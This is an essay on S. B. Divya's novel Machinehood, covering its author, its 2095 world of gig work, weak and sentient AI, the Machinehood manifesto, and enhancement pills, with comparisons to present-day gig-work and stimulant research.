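# S. B. Divya's Machinehood on gig work, automation and human enhancement

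## The novel, its author and the world of 2095

*Machinehood* is a science fiction novel by S. B. Divya, an Indian-born engineer and writer who lives in Southern California. Saga Press published it in March 2021, and it was a finalist for the Nebula and Locus awards, two of the genre's main prizes. The story takes place in 2095, when machines do most of the world's work. People earn their living from gigs, short paid jobs with no lasting employment, and take pills that sharpen the mind or speed up the body so that they can still get hired. Then an underground group murders one of the financiers behind those pills and orders the world to stop making them. Divya tells the story as a thriller, with a covert mission and a hidden mastermind, but the conflict is about what happens to people who must compete with machines for work.

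### Divya's career and the origin of the book

Divya moved to the United States at the age of five and entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as a physics student. Halfway through, she switched to computational neuroscience, which treats the brain as a system that processes information. She graduated in 1996 and later took a master's degree in signal processing at the University of California, San Diego. S.B. Divya (2025) says in her website biography that she worked for twenty years as an electrical engineer, in fields including machine learning, semiconductors, digital music and medical devices. She also holds two patents that, according to Jha in *The Maximalist*, contributed to the modern pulse oximeter, the clip that reads a patient's blood oxygen through a fingertip. One of them addressed the need to alert staff when the clip slips off a sedated patient.

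Much of the novel's technology comes from that working life. In Embedded's *Room In Your Heart for Your Robot*, a 2022 podcast interview, Divya attributed about 80 per cent of the book's AI to personal knowledge and at most 20 per cent to futurist ideas. Friends had been asking why someone who worked in AI had never written a story about it. She answered that the subject would not fit into a short story. *Machinehood* itself began as one, but it did not work for readers at a workshop, and she concluded that she was cramming too much into thirty pages.

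Divya began developing the ideas in 2016 and wrote the first draft in 2017. She recalled in Purple Pencil Project's *Writing has always recharged me…* that she was still working in the technology industry, where machine learning and automation were moving quickly and people around her were discussing the future of human work. The story changed drastically as it grew, and AI and labour became its main themes. Before drafting, she spent several weeks on research and made up a decade-by-decade history from the present to 2095. She explained in Continuous Revelations' *S. B. Divya Interview* (2021) that she gave this history just enough detail to make herself believe it. She planned the plot far less and had to rewrite the whole book about three times.

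Divya told Embedded's hosts that she was extrapolating the novel's economy from trends she could already see, including the conversion of jobs into gigs and the pressure to make money from hobbies and everyday life. She followed these trends to their "natural endpoints" and left readers to decide whether the result was a warning.

### The story up to the ultimatum

By 2095, climate change has made parts of the planet uninhabitable and most people live in dense towers, but democracy survives in the United States and India, where most of the action takes place. In *Ian Mond Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya*, Mond (2021) stresses how unusual it is that no totalitarian regime in this near-future novel has used the disaster to seize control of everyone. Tiny flying cameras film nearly everything that happens in public. Software assistants speak into people's ears through implants, and home equipment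 can make medicines as well as meals.

Most of the narration follows two sisters-in-law. Welga Ramírez, a former special forces soldier in the US Marines, works as a shield, a bodyguard who protects wealthy clients in front of cameras and a tipping audience. She has a steady job with Platinum Shield Services, which the narration describes as a "rarity of modern life". The book opens on her thirty-fifth birthday, when she has three months left on her contract and is already training her replacement. She can still pass the entrance physical for the Marines' special operations command, but she expects no renewal because the company cares at least as much about youth and looks as about fitness.

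Welga has been saving for five years to start a business. In the opening chapter, which the Indian news site Scroll.in printed as *Humans compete with AI in this science fiction novel set in 2095*, she wants to fund chefs who cook food that takes hours, in a world where automated kitchens cook fast for their owners' convenience. Although the business is devoted to slow cooking, her chefs would have to take pills for speed and stamina to compete with the kitchens.

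Nithya, who is married to Welga's brother Luis, does biological research as gig work from the family's flat in Chennai, in southern India. According to *Beyond the Organic*, a scholarly article that quotes the novel at length (Akhtar, Falgaroo and Hussain, 2024), she helps design juvers, the pills that speed up healing, for a company named Synaxel Technologies. She is a contractor and earns nothing when she is not working. Luis is out of work, so the household, which includes a young daughter, lives on Nithya's income.

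At the start of the book, Welga's client is Briella Jackson, one of the world's biggest pill funders, the wealthy people who finance the development of new pills. Attackers kill Jackson in broad daylight, in front of Welga. According to the plot summary on S.B. Divya's website, the same group strikes several other major funders at the same moment, and its operatives seem to be part human and part machine, which nobody has seen before. The killing is also shocking because people in 2095 seldom die from violence.

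An unknown group called the Machinehood takes responsibility. In a message that appears in Nithya's field of vision, it demands that all production of pills and drugs end within a week, by March 19, "or we will make it happen". In smaller text underneath, the group says it is time to stop distinguishing between organic and inorganic intelligence, and that all intelligent machines, humans included, deserve the rights of persons. Halting production would threaten people's jobs and also cause widespread illness, because daily pills protect the population against engineered diseases. The US government suspects that the al-Muwahhidun, an old enemy and a caliphate in North-West Africa, is behind the name, and brings Welga back into intelligence work to find out.

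### Weak and sentient AI

In the panic that follows, thousands of people destroy their own robots because they fear that a new kind of machine intelligence is about to take over. The fear depends on a distinction Divya draws in the first pages.

Engineers have long distinguished weak AI from strong AI. As Divya explained to Embedded's hosts, a weak AI can carry out a complex task, such as playing chess, but cannot apply what it has learned to other kinds of task. A strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, can generalise across many kinds of task, as people and animals do. Divya kept "weak" for the novel and shortened "weak AI" to WAI, which most of its characters pronounce "why". She replaced "strong" with "sentient" (SAI), partly because she assumed the vocabulary would have changed by 2095, and partly because she thinks the public really wants machines like the robots of *Star Wars*,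 which seem to think for themselves. When the story opens, weak AI is everywhere and nobody is known to have built a sentient AI.

The opening scene shows what a weak AI lacks. Welga, out for a run in Chennai, orders black coffee from a vendor-bot and gets one the colour of mud. She points out that it has milk in it, and the bot agrees: "Yes, very little milk. This is black coffee." An elderly vendor across the street overhears, calls her over and serves her coffee without milk.

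The vendor also explains the error. The bot runs on a WAI that wasn't designed to serve foreigners. It classified Welga as a local because of her brown skin and dark hair, and presumably locals who ask for black coffee accept a splash of milk. The vendor worked out that she came from elsewhere from the shape of her nose and cheeks, her lack of gold jewellery and her bare forehead, where many local women wear a mark. The bot can make coffee, but it fails here because Welga falls outside the cases it can handle and it cannot use her complaint to work out what she meant.

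"They work faster, but human is smarter," the vendor concludes about bots. In *How Long Are We Really Going to Distinguish Between Humans, Cyborgs*, the podcaster Rob Wolf introduces his interview with Divya by treating this remark as a sign of a tension that runs through the whole book: people rely on bots to run their homes and their economy, but live in fear of falling behind them. The remark shouldn't be taken as the book's own view, because the vendor competes with the bots and has gained little from being smarter, working at a folding table with some basic burners under a roof of plastic sheeting. According to the narration a few lines later, artificial intelligences have dominated the labour force for decades, and much of the human workforce does "little more than babysit bots".

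Later the same morning Welga watches the day's top news video, in which a robot child-minder answers a small boy's endless questions with what sounds like affection and exasperation. In the caption, the robot is billed as the world's first emergent AI, followed by the question of whether it is real. Welga decides that some machine rights group has faked it, and the video's public reliability rating falls as she watches. She wonders what a sentient AI would do differently from Por Qué, her own assistant, which is choosing her make-up. She thinks Por Qué would never take initiative as a human does, but Divya gives the reader reason to doubt how firm that distinction is. In Cosmic Log's *‘Machinehood’ casts humanhood in a new light* (2021), Divya asked at what point something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck should count as a duck, "Even if it wasn't born from a duck." When one of Embedded's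 hosts remarked in 2022 that he would have called the novel's weak AIs strong if he had met one that day, Divya replied that the goalposts keep moving.

### The manifesto's history of work

The Machinehood rejects the distinction altogether. In the *Machinehood Manifesto*, the group's founding text, its members accuse humanity of deluding itself for its own advantage, because as long as people call their machines weak, they need not grant them any rights. Many chapters open with extracts from the manifesto, which also explain how the economy of 2095 came about.

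The group presents history as a series of labour revolutions driven by technology. After every major advance, wealth gathers in a few hands until a political correction, sometimes a bloody one, redistributes power. The correction at the end of the Digital Age abolished corporations "as socioeconomic entities" and put the individual first. The gig economy followed. According to the manifesto, people once worked their own land, then served one wealthy family for life, then one corporation for life, then a succession of employers for some years each. Now they do half a dozen small jobs in a day. The group concedes that workers can move around the world more freely than ever, but argues that paid work has become unreliable and that the individual, with no institution for support, is at the mercy of an oligarchy of financiers and politicians.

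This account is sweeping and gives no dates, laws or countries. Companies still exist in 2095, since Platinum employs Welga and Synaxel gives Nithya her contracts. The claim about corporations therefore most likely means that they have lost their old place in society, including their role as the source of a lasting job for most people. Strikingly, the rebels blame insecure work on the reform that broke the corporations, not on corporations growing too strong. The reform was meant to free workers, but it also removed the longest commitment that most employers had ever made.

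Gautam Bhatia, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, sees a similarity to the work of Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described a "double movement" in which markets spread into more and more of life and societies push back to protect themselves. Bhatia counts the Machinehood as one channel of that pushback. The comparison fits, though according to the manifesto the last round of pushback helped cause the present trouble.

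### The manifesto and its author

Divya has put the whole manifesto on the novel's website under her own copyright, with its seven articles on a separate page, *Declaration of Rights*. The text belongs to a character, though it is easy to mistake for an essay by the novelist. The leader of the Machinehood is Ao Tara, a monk who was once a woman named Josephine Lee, and Divya has described her as "the antagonist and Machinehood mastermind". The manifesto she stands behind ends with an ultimatum to humans: join the Machinehood or "render yourselves extinct". Lee's journals also appear in the novel, and the history they give her affects how everything the group says reads. Akhtar and colleagues trace her transformation to the deaths of an uncle and a son, both victims of the enhancements that people use to keep working.

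To write the novel's manifesto, Divya told Jha, she studied famous ones, including the *Communist Manifesto*, the United Nations declaration on human rights and the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Jha was reminded most of "A Cyborg Manifesto", a 1985 essay in which the feminist scholar Donna Haraway rejected rigid boundaries between human, animal and machine, and Divya confirmed that she had researched that too. She did not say which passages draw on which model, but some influences seem clear. The division of workers into opposed classes recalls Marx and Engels, the numbered articles on persecution and slavery recall the UN declaration, and the readiness to kill for a critique of technology recalls Kaczynski. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya* (2021) credits her with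 catching "the droning, didactic tone of manifesto-speak everywhere".

Divya shares some of the rebels' views. In interviews she has questioned the idea that humans are inherently worth more than everything else, and has asked when machines that supply so much free labour should acquire rights. But she disagrees with them about pills. The Machinehood kills people to stop production of the pills, whereas Divya told Cosmic Log that she "100% would" take them if they existed, because she has a body that fails her fairly regularly.

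## How people earn: gigs, tips and funders

The Machinehood complains that paid work has become unreliable. Divya illustrates this through two women who are both doing better than many. Welga supplements her wages with tips from strangers, and Nithya lives on contracts from the pill industry.

### Swarms and tip jars

Swarms of tiny cameras have filmed public places since Welga was a child, and she launches her own swarm from a charging tray in her hotel room. Other people can watch the feed. In the chapter that Scroll.in printed, she has fewer followers than a celebrity, and most of her fans live on the other side of the world from Chennai. When she checks her outfit on the morning of her birthday, a few admirers give her a thumbs-up, a man in Kentucky advises her to cover up for the sake of her soul, and one viewer puts a small coin in her tip jar, a public account for such payments.

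Most of this attention earns Welga nothing, and she has to spend money to attract it. Her client, the pill funder Briella Jackson, dresses impeccably and expects the same of anyone who stands beside her. Welga can't afford the best clothes, so she buys a mid-level outfit from a designer in Peru and thinks it "ought to earn its cost in tips, at least". An employer that wanted smart guards might once have supplied a uniform, but Welga buys her own clothes and relies on viewers' tips to recover the money. Her tips also depend on whom she protects, and she expects a good day partly because Jackson is so prominent.

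Tips can also replace prices. The elderly coffee vendor refuses Welga's money and wishes her a happy birthday. Welga then has her software assistant tip the vendor double the average local cost of a cup, and the payment goes through in a second. The vendor gains from Welga's generosity, but another customer could have taken the coffee without paying.

Welga needs her savings because Platinum won't renew her contract. In the longer extract on Amazon's *Machinehood* page, she meets her replacement, Jady Ammanuel, who is twenty-four and has newer implants, and she thinks, "I'm obsolete in every way." She could take a desk job like that of her boss, Ahmed Hassan, who directs the field teams from San Francisco, but office work has never suited her. She intends to put her savings into the restaurant plan, knowing she may lose everything and have to start again. She doesn't include a pension, severance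 pay or unemployment benefit in her calculations.

### Why clients pay for human guards

Hassan explains the economics of shield work in a speech that Gautam Bhatia quotes in Strange Horizons. Human guards cost more, he says, but they are good publicity. When protesters hurt a shield, viewers feel bad and see the shield's pain as a penalty for the client, who looks more human and seems only to be acting in self-defence. The protesters are performing for the same audience, and both sides hope to get money from it. The protesters want attention and donations, and they avoid doing real harm because it would damage their reputations.

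In MPR News' *'Machinehood' upgrades Asimov's 3 laws of robotics* (2021), the novelist Fran Wilde writes that by 2095, bodyguard and public relations specialist are the same job. A Kirkus review in the Iowa City Public Library's catalogue calls the trade "all theater". Welga is good at both parts of the job. According to Publishers Weekly's *Machinehood* review, she enjoys performing for the swarms and adds stylish moves to her fights.

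The theatre is dangerous, though. *An Unexamined Dystopia in “Machinehood”*, in Chicago Review of Books, points out that the protesters set bombs, fire real guns and send in murderous robots, and that people rarely die only because medicine has become so good. Hassan's model also doesn't fit Jackson's killers, because it assumes opponents need the public to like them.

A shield is one of the few workers in the novel whom clients prefer to a machine because a human can suffer. By contrast, the American president pulled out the army's combat troops and sent bots to the front after suicide bombers killed the rest of Welga's squad in Marrakech in 2088. Soldiers' deaths presumably hurt him politically, whereas a shield's injuries make the client more sympathetic.

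Bhatia reads the protests as a critique of a society in which even dissent has become a commodity. The Chicago reviewer instead sees a "troubling ideological move" that makes "protester" a synonym for "terrorist" and so justifies the armed guards of the rich. Hassan's speech fits Bhatia's reading better, since a terrorist wouldn't worry about donations. But Hassan's firm profits from these fights, and he never names the protesters' cause.

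### Nithya's budget

Tips help Nithya much less. As Wolfe observes, nearly everyone in the novel seems to have a tip jar, but audiences tip only for what they can see and enjoy. Nithya works in the family's flat, and local custom in Chennai keeps swarms out of the home, although cameras in the walls let relatives look in. Her work as a biologist may matter to millions of patients, but watching her think about pills would be dull even if the public could see her.

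The Chicago reviewer notes that Nithya struggles to decide when to pay for air conditioning or the dishwasher. Yet her flat has technology well beyond today's. Mond mentions 3D printing and a smart metal called blox that lets her remodel rooms almost instantly. Her income is also insecure, because an unplanned pregnancy would stop her from taking flow, the pill that sharpens her mind for work.

### What funders pay for

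Much of the money Nithya and Welga earn comes from funders. Mond points out that Nithya improves pills for the people Welga guards. Wolfe calls them "essentially speculators" who build up considerable wealth and influence. That suggests they invest in a pill before anyone knows whether it will sell, but neither he nor Mond explains how funders choose projects or what share of the profits they take. In the *Machinehood Manifesto*, the rebels mention funders only as one half of an oligarchy, alongside "governors".

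The funders' power becomes clearer when Nithya finds evidence of serious misconduct in pill production. Mond notes that by exposing the health risks, she endangers her career and her family's only income. Anyone skilled enough to discover such a problem probably earns a living from the industry that caused it, which can easily drop a contractor.

Funders don't control everything. Hugo Book Club Blog's *The Humanity Of Machinehood* (2021) describes a market in which hobbyists as well as giant corporations design pills, under some government oversight. Private funding also extends beyond pills. When Welga watches the video of a seemingly sentient child-minder, she wants to know who designed the bot and who funded it. Her own way out of insecure work is to become a small funder, and she describes her business as "funding a group of chefs".

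### Designers, gigsters and bot-nannies

The Machinehood accuses this oligarchy of dividing human workers into "designers", whom it exploits for their cognitive power, and "gigsters", who rely on temporary, low-skilled jobs. The rebels see machines divided the same way, with artificial intelligences doing knowledge work and bots doing physical work. They reject both divisions as false, and argue that whenever one group of workers has to compete with another, the oligarchy gains power and the workers lose it.

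Divya's main characters don't fit neatly into these classes. Nithya thinks for a living, which makes her a designer, but she earns nothing between contracts. Welga has elite training and a steady job, but she sells a physical performance. Her father and brother, who hustle for gigs, come closest to the manifesto's gigsters. The two labels describe the kind of work people do but are a poor guide to how secure they are.

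Below both classes is a kind of work that hardly counts as work. In a passage that Bhatia quotes, Welga recalls that manual workers like her father put on exoskeletons to compete with machines, and researchers like her mother took pills. When that wasn't enough, people became bot-nannies, "glorified babysitters" who accompany the machines that do the real work. On her birthday, Welga's feed shows her father walking beside a type of bot she doesn't recognise, presumably on the way to a gig.

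The coffee scene offers a plausible reason to pay someone to oversee a bot. The vendor-bot stood alone, so nobody was there to notice that it had misunderstood its customer. A person with ordinary judgement could have corrected the mistake in seconds, but would have had nothing to do for most of the day. The rebels regard such a life as a waste. "We stultify ourselves as we oversee a bot doing all the real work," they write. They add that for decades people have also trained intelligent machines, often to take over their own jobs.

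### Gig work and AI training in 2025 and 2026

Gig work is already common, though it is not yet the normal way to earn a living worldwide. The United Nations Development Programme's *Harnessing the Gig Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the global labour force. The range is wide because these workers are hard to count, and it excludes offline gigs. In China, more than 200 million people, about 40 per cent of the urban labour force, depend on some kind of flexible work.

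Natarajan, Barua and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, interviewed 12 experts and a small number of online workers aged 20 to 30. The workers liked the flexibility but found it hard to predict their income. One Indonesian worker said a domestic client might pay $200 to $300 for a job, while a foreign client might pay $600 to $900 for a similar one. Contracts were often vague about payment dates, the work required and what would happen in a dispute. Some Indian workers had a steadier basic income because clients kept them on retainers.

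The same workers were adapting to AI at their own expense, and none had received formal training in it. In Indonesia, most clients expected faster work because the tools existed, and some encouraged freelancers to use them. Some workers thought simple jobs were disappearing, but when Natarajan and colleagues compared job postings before and after the public release of generative AI, they found only a weak decline that was not statistically significant. Their interviews are better evidence of the pressure on workers than of how many jobs AI has removed.

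Welga's income depends on viewers, and the opening chapter mentions no company that takes a cut of her tips. Present-day freelancers, by contrast, complain of high platform fees and of software that matches them with clients in ways they can't inspect. UNDP's *The gig economy is reshaping work in Asia and the Pacific* describes opaque systems that allocate tasks, set prices, rank workers and discipline them, often with no means of appeal. A freelancer who drops in a ranking may never find out why, while Welga at least knows why an outfit failed if the tips don't come.

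The people who prepare data for AI are the closest match to the manifesto's two classes. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, reports on interviews with ten such workers in China and Australia, part of a study still under way. Workers with doctorates or similar qualifications who live in rich countries can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour for specialised tasks, but these are rare. Most of the interviewees did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally received as little as A$6 a day or less, a rate at which it takes more than two months to earn what a specialist makes in an hour.

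These workers have no formal contracts, and the platforms classify them as "users". Chinese platforms often pay only after a human or an AI agent has approved the work, and the workers don't know which is judging them. They can spend hours on tasks and receive nothing. All ten reported that work was becoming scarcer as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower.

Much of this labour consists of correcting a machine's errors or handling cases too ambiguous for it, much like the bot-nanny's job. But in the novel the bot does most of the work and the human does very little, whereas Yang found people doing demanding work, with eye strain and back pain, behind systems that look automatic. One complained that the companies "get the credit for the intelligence". Ten interviews can't establish how typical this is, but they give a reason to doubt Welga's assumption that whoever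 accompanies a machine is merely babysitting it.

### Job creators, unions and basic income

The most serious criticism of the novel's economics comes from the Chicago Review of Books. Its reviewer finds the portrait of gig life plausible and "extremely bleak", but thinks Divya never addresses its causes. The word "funders" implies that the rich create everyone else's jobs, and the characters seem to accept this. The reviewer also finds it strange to write about automation and unfair labour "without even mentioning any form of labor organization or welfare policy".

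The charge about job creators is only partly fair. The Machinehood attacks the funders as oligarchs, and Nithya's discovery gives readers good reason to distrust the industry they finance. But the people who object to the whole system are murderers, and Divya makes no similar case through a more sympathetic character. The plot also partly supports the funders' view of themselves, since ending pill production would take away people's livelihoods.

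The reviewer has a stronger case on unions and welfare, and the manifesto supports it. The manifesto identifies unstable paid work as a problem, but none of the seven articles in its declaration of rights covers wages, hours, collective bargaining or an income for people without work. The articles call for legal personhood for every intelligence and an end to slavery, but gigsters would still have to keep looking for gigs if all seven were adopted.

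Natarajan and colleagues recommend social protection designed for real gig workers, including health insurance, and collective bargaining by region or occupation. They cite Serbia, where online workers formed an association to protest against a new tax regime and won further negotiations with the country's president. Perhaps unions disappeared in Divya's future along with the corporations they used to bargain with. That would be believable, but Divya doesn't say so.

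In the 2022 interview, Jha asked Divya how the major economies were adapting to AI and gig work. She was worried about the treatment of labour and thought that society would need "radical changes (like free college or universal basic income)" to handle the technology of the coming decades. With a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, Welga could risk her savings without risking destitution, and Nithya could turn down a contract.

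This remark shows that Divya doesn't believe the market will look after workers by itself, so nobody should attribute the characters' assumptions to her. But she made it a year after publication and was talking about the real world, so it doesn't fill the gap in the novel, where nobody in 2095 proposes a basic income.

A better defence is that Divya extends present trends without judging them, and the missing safety net is one of those trends. She made a similar point when Wolf wondered why people in the novel don't leave the work to bots and take up art. Divya answered that people also expected leisure from the factories and tractors of the early twentieth century, yet many jobs today demand 50 or 60 hours a week. This explains why machines alone wouldn't free anyone in 2095. The novel would have been more persuasive if one character had remembered that governments once tried to share the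 gains, or had asked why they stopped.

### Whether the book is a dystopia

One of Embedded's hosts assumed that Divya had put tip jars and payments from strangers in the "bad bucket". Divya hadn't intended to, but she wasn't praising the gig economy either and didn't mind if readers disliked it. She also said the book as a whole isn't a dystopia, because a dystopia has to take things to an extreme and "plenty of people" in the novel live good and reasonably happy lives. Among critics, Mond welcomes the novel's liveable future, while the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Divya, S B* classes the setting as dystopian.

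Bhatia takes a position between them. He agrees that there is no totalitarian centre of power, but sees a series of "micro-dystopias" that together make the world unappealing for most people in it. To some extent he and Divya define the word differently, but their real disagreement is about consent. Divya thinks people would accept this way of life because they have already accepted so much of it, while Bhatia thinks the system has so much inertia that alternatives seem impossible. If he is right, people's acceptance is weak evidence that they are content. Welga's case supports him, because she is good at her job and well paid, yet at thirty-five she is planning for the possibility of losing everything.

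Divya's side of the argument is stronger, however, on the parts of life in 2095 other than earning. The Hugo Book Club Blog reviewers call the future "not entirely dystopian" and credit automatic kitchens, easy global travel and medical printers with raising living standards. They also mention, without alarm, that micro-auctions allocate health care, but they don't explain who bids. If doctors compete for patients, treatment may be cheap, but medicine has become another gig. A family that has to think twice about the dishwasher will often be outbid if patients compete for doctors.

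## How people keep up: pills, exoskeletons and implants

Nithya earns her living by improving pills, and Welga relies on them to do her job. Divya told Embedded's hosts that a pill in 2095 is a capsule full of micromachines and nanomachines, devices a few thousandths of a millimetre across or smaller. They enter the bloodstream, and some can cross the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. She took the idea from laboratories trying to build "smart pills" for medical treatment. She told Wolf that these might clear a patient's arteries or help with heart problems.

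Because pills are machines, an enemy can switch them off. In the longer extract on Amazon, Welga recalls that the people who killed her squad in Marrakech had devices that deactivated the soldiers' pills, radios and bots. Implants can regulate what a pill does. Jady Ammanuel, the recruit replacing Welga, has more sensors than she does to monitor the body's responses, and faster feedback to control the pills' effects.

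### Pills for work and doses for survival

People take four main kinds of pill to perform better or recover faster. Flow improves focus and thinking, zips quicken movement and reactions, buffs add strength and endurance, and juvers speed up healing. Nithya takes flow for her research, while Welga uses zips to protect her clients. The rich take pills too. The pill funder Briella Jackson is alone in her hotel suite in a "flow trance" on the morning of her murder.

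Simon & Schuster's summary lists these separately from the daily doses that protect people against "designer diseases". In the *Machinehood Manifesto*, the rebels explain that tiny drones spread human-engineered bacteria and viruses, which now do far more harm than natural ones. Households make fresh countermeasures every day. Workers might lose a contract if they gave up flow, but they could die without the daily dose. Bhatia notes in Strange Horizons that the novel refers to an earlier era of mass death and conveys a constant sense that it could return.

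The Machinehood complains that competition forces people to damage their bodies. That complaint applies to zips and flow, but the ultimatum also covers the protective doses.

### How medicine moved into the home

Divya had read warnings from climatologists and epidemiologists that global warming would bring more pandemics this century. She set her fictional ones in the 2030s and 2040s, and Covid-19 arrived before the book came out. During a pandemic, people need vaccines, antibiotics and antiviral drugs quickly, and long distribution chains delay them. Divya reasoned that this would move drug production out of central factories. In the novel, people often print their pills at home by 2095, as the Hugo Book Club Blog reviewers point out.

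The rebels call the underlying technology "table-top bioengineering" and say it gives everyone a power that only governments and other large organisations used to have. But the same equipment can presumably make germs as well as cures, so the technology that freed households from distant suppliers may also have helped create the diseases they now have to guard against each morning. The rebels don't make this connection, although Bhatia mentions that home genetic engineering has had tragic results.

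Pills then spread from the sick to the healthy. Divya told Wolf that things that start as necessities can become commodities. Once a capsule can deliver machines to the brain to treat a disease, its maker can sell another version to healthy people who want to concentrate longer. In the novel, this trade grows so large that biotechnology drives the economy, as transistors and the internet drove the digital one.

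### Exoskeletons and implants

Before there were bot-nannies, "mechs" like Welga's father wore exoskeletons, powered frames that add strength, and operated machinery with virtual-reality visors and touch-based haptic gloves. Welga doesn't fit her parents' division between exoskeletons for manual workers and pills for researchers, because she does physical work but takes pills for extra speed.

Her father could at least take his equipment off at the end of a shift. The manifesto also describes mech suits "integrated with human bodies", which let people carry, run or endure like a machine, and criticizes such devices for straining the body inside them. Veemods, people with voluntary modifications, go furthest. Some have modified themselves so extremely that they may no longer be able to have children with other humans.

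Most people in the novel want something less drastic. The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes the novel's description of a "promised land", "always a few years out of reach", where people would stay "mostly organic and outwardly the same" but match the bots for speed, strength, intelligence and reliability. Pills suit that hope better than exoskeletons do, because nobody can see them working.

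The pills also avoid surgery. Neuralink, a company backed by Elon Musk, is developing implants that connect the brain to a computer. Divya told Cosmic Log that she doubted its business model because surgery is "pretty much the last thing you want to do", and that a commercially viable product would ideally be something people could swallow. Her argument is about what would sell, and it doesn't establish that a swallowed machine would be safer in the long run.

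Implants exist in 2095, but Welga has more electronics in her body than most people in the world. She got her most advanced implants, for sound, vision and network access, as a soldier, and she still has them although they have aged. Pills are easier to upgrade because a person can take a different one the next day.

### Welga's spasms and the missing warnings

Welga starts having tremors and muscle spasms. According to Jha, they begin immediately after she takes zips. Nithya investigates and confirms that the pills are the cause, and that the damage to Welga's nervous system could become permanent if she keeps taking them. As Mond notes, Welga hides this from her old intelligence bosses when she accepts the mission to Marrakech.

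Nithya suspects that the manufacturers have concealed some of the side effects. Something blocks her search for more information at first, but she eventually traces it to Josephine Lee, who became the leader of the Machinehood. Welga's hunt for the killers also leads to Lee.

Jha compares the suspected cover-up with the case of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller whose maker knew it was highly addictive and hid this. Divya had the opioid crisis in mind too, and mentioned it when Embedded's hosts asked about the responsibilities of ethicists in the book. The companies hide similar information in both cases, but people keep taking the products for different reasons. OxyContin created a craving, while Welga needs zips to be good at her job. A warning label might have protected some OxyContin patients, but it would do less to protect a bodyguard whose rivals all take zips.

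Divya attributes the harm to a cycle of regulation and deregulation rather than to one bad company. She told Jha that governments make strict laws, people find ways around them and the laws are relaxed. Some people then make choices that hurt them, or that society regards as harmful, and the rules tighten again. The novel's history includes several periods of deregulation in which people took enhancement too far. The wrong kind of pill in the wrong body could cause a painful death, and overuse of cybernetics eventually killed the surrounding living tissue.

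Divya summarized the process as "two steps forward, one step back", which is fairly optimistic given that people must be harmed before anything is corrected. Correction also depends on someone being able to trace the harm. Regulators can question a company about its pill, but by 2095 a hobbyist may have designed the pill and the patient may have printed it in the kitchen. Divya expects people to keep asking who is responsible when such a choice goes wrong, and home production makes that question harder to answer.

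### Whether workers can refuse

Civilians take flow and zips because of pressure from work, and nothing in the published accounts of the novel suggests that the law requires it. The Hugo Book Club Blog reviewers write that people's employment is "contingent on their willingness to punish their bodies" and nervous systems beyond natural limits. A biologist may refuse flow, but if her competitors take it she will probably lose contracts to them, and each new user makes it harder for everyone else to refuse. Some people don't have that choice because they can't afford the pills, as the rebels imply when they refer to "those who can afford pills".

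Nithya can't take flow while she is pregnant, which threatens the family's income. According to Chicago Review of Books, she also can't get a legal abortion because her husband, Luis, won't give permission. Divya told Jha that she saw abortion, medicine and technological enhancement as related questions of bodily autonomy. The Chicago reviewer objects that the novel turns this plot into a story about the couple's reconciliation and neglects the injustice. That is a fair complaint about a book so interested in who controls people's bodies.

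The same reviewer is harsher about Welga's plan for a restaurant business with pill-taking chefs. In the chapter that Scroll.in printed, Welga imagines she will revolutionise how people cook and eat. The reviewer calls the plan "a nightmarish vision for anyone who has worked in food service" and considers it a red flag that no character objects.

The criticism has force because Welga has spent years in a job that rewards her for taking pills, and her way out is to pay other people to do the same. The pills would help the chefs chop, stir and stay on their feet, but they wouldn't make slow food cook faster. Nithya's link between zips and nerve damage is also evidence against the plan. No character makes that connection, but a reader can work out what a career of speed-enhanced cooking might do to a chef.

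Divya's enthusiasm for pills may help explain why the book doesn't condemn them outright. Her unreliable body makes her want them, and she told Cosmic Log that it also helped inspire what happens to Welga. When Embedded's hosts asked her to choose an enhancement, she picked a better memory. She also told them that long Covid had left her unable to juggle several jobs and had kept her from returning to engineering. A pill that restored stamina would both treat someone in that position and help them return to work.

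In Continuous Revelations, Divya predicted that people would come to count many more interventions as "medically necessary", especially with climate change and space travel. She didn't think this would lead to a eugenic future, and she denied that enhanced descendants would be morally superior to present-day humans. She told Wolf that people in the novel take pills to collaborate with machines as well as to compete with them, because someone who works alongside an AI has to keep up with it. Collaboration is a more hopeful purpose, but it doesn't make the pills easier to refuse, because a worker who can't keep up with an AI partner is as likely to lose the job as one who can't outperform an AI competitor.

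### What stimulants do for healthy adults

Nobody sells flow today, but many healthy people take prescription stimulants in the hope of a similar effect. The best known are methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which treats the uncontrollable sleepiness of narcolepsy. Experiments with these drugs can show whether greater effort leads to better work, but not whether swallowed machines would work, because the drugs are ordinary chemicals.

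Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this on 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each person attended four sessions at least a week apart and took a different capsule at each, in varying order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (another stimulant), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes later, the participants began eight "knapsack" problems, each of which they tried twice. They saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had up to four minutes to choose the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit.

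The drugs made people try harder. Participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems after taking methylphenidate as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate and seven more times on dextroamphetamine. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant.

The extra effort didn't improve the quality of the work. Participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference on the drugs. The total value they packed fell slightly, and the average value they gained per move fell clearly on all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People who were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who were less productive tended to rise above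 it. Bowman and colleagues found that participants' first attempts at filling the knapsack became more random, and concluded that the drugs made them persistent but less systematic.

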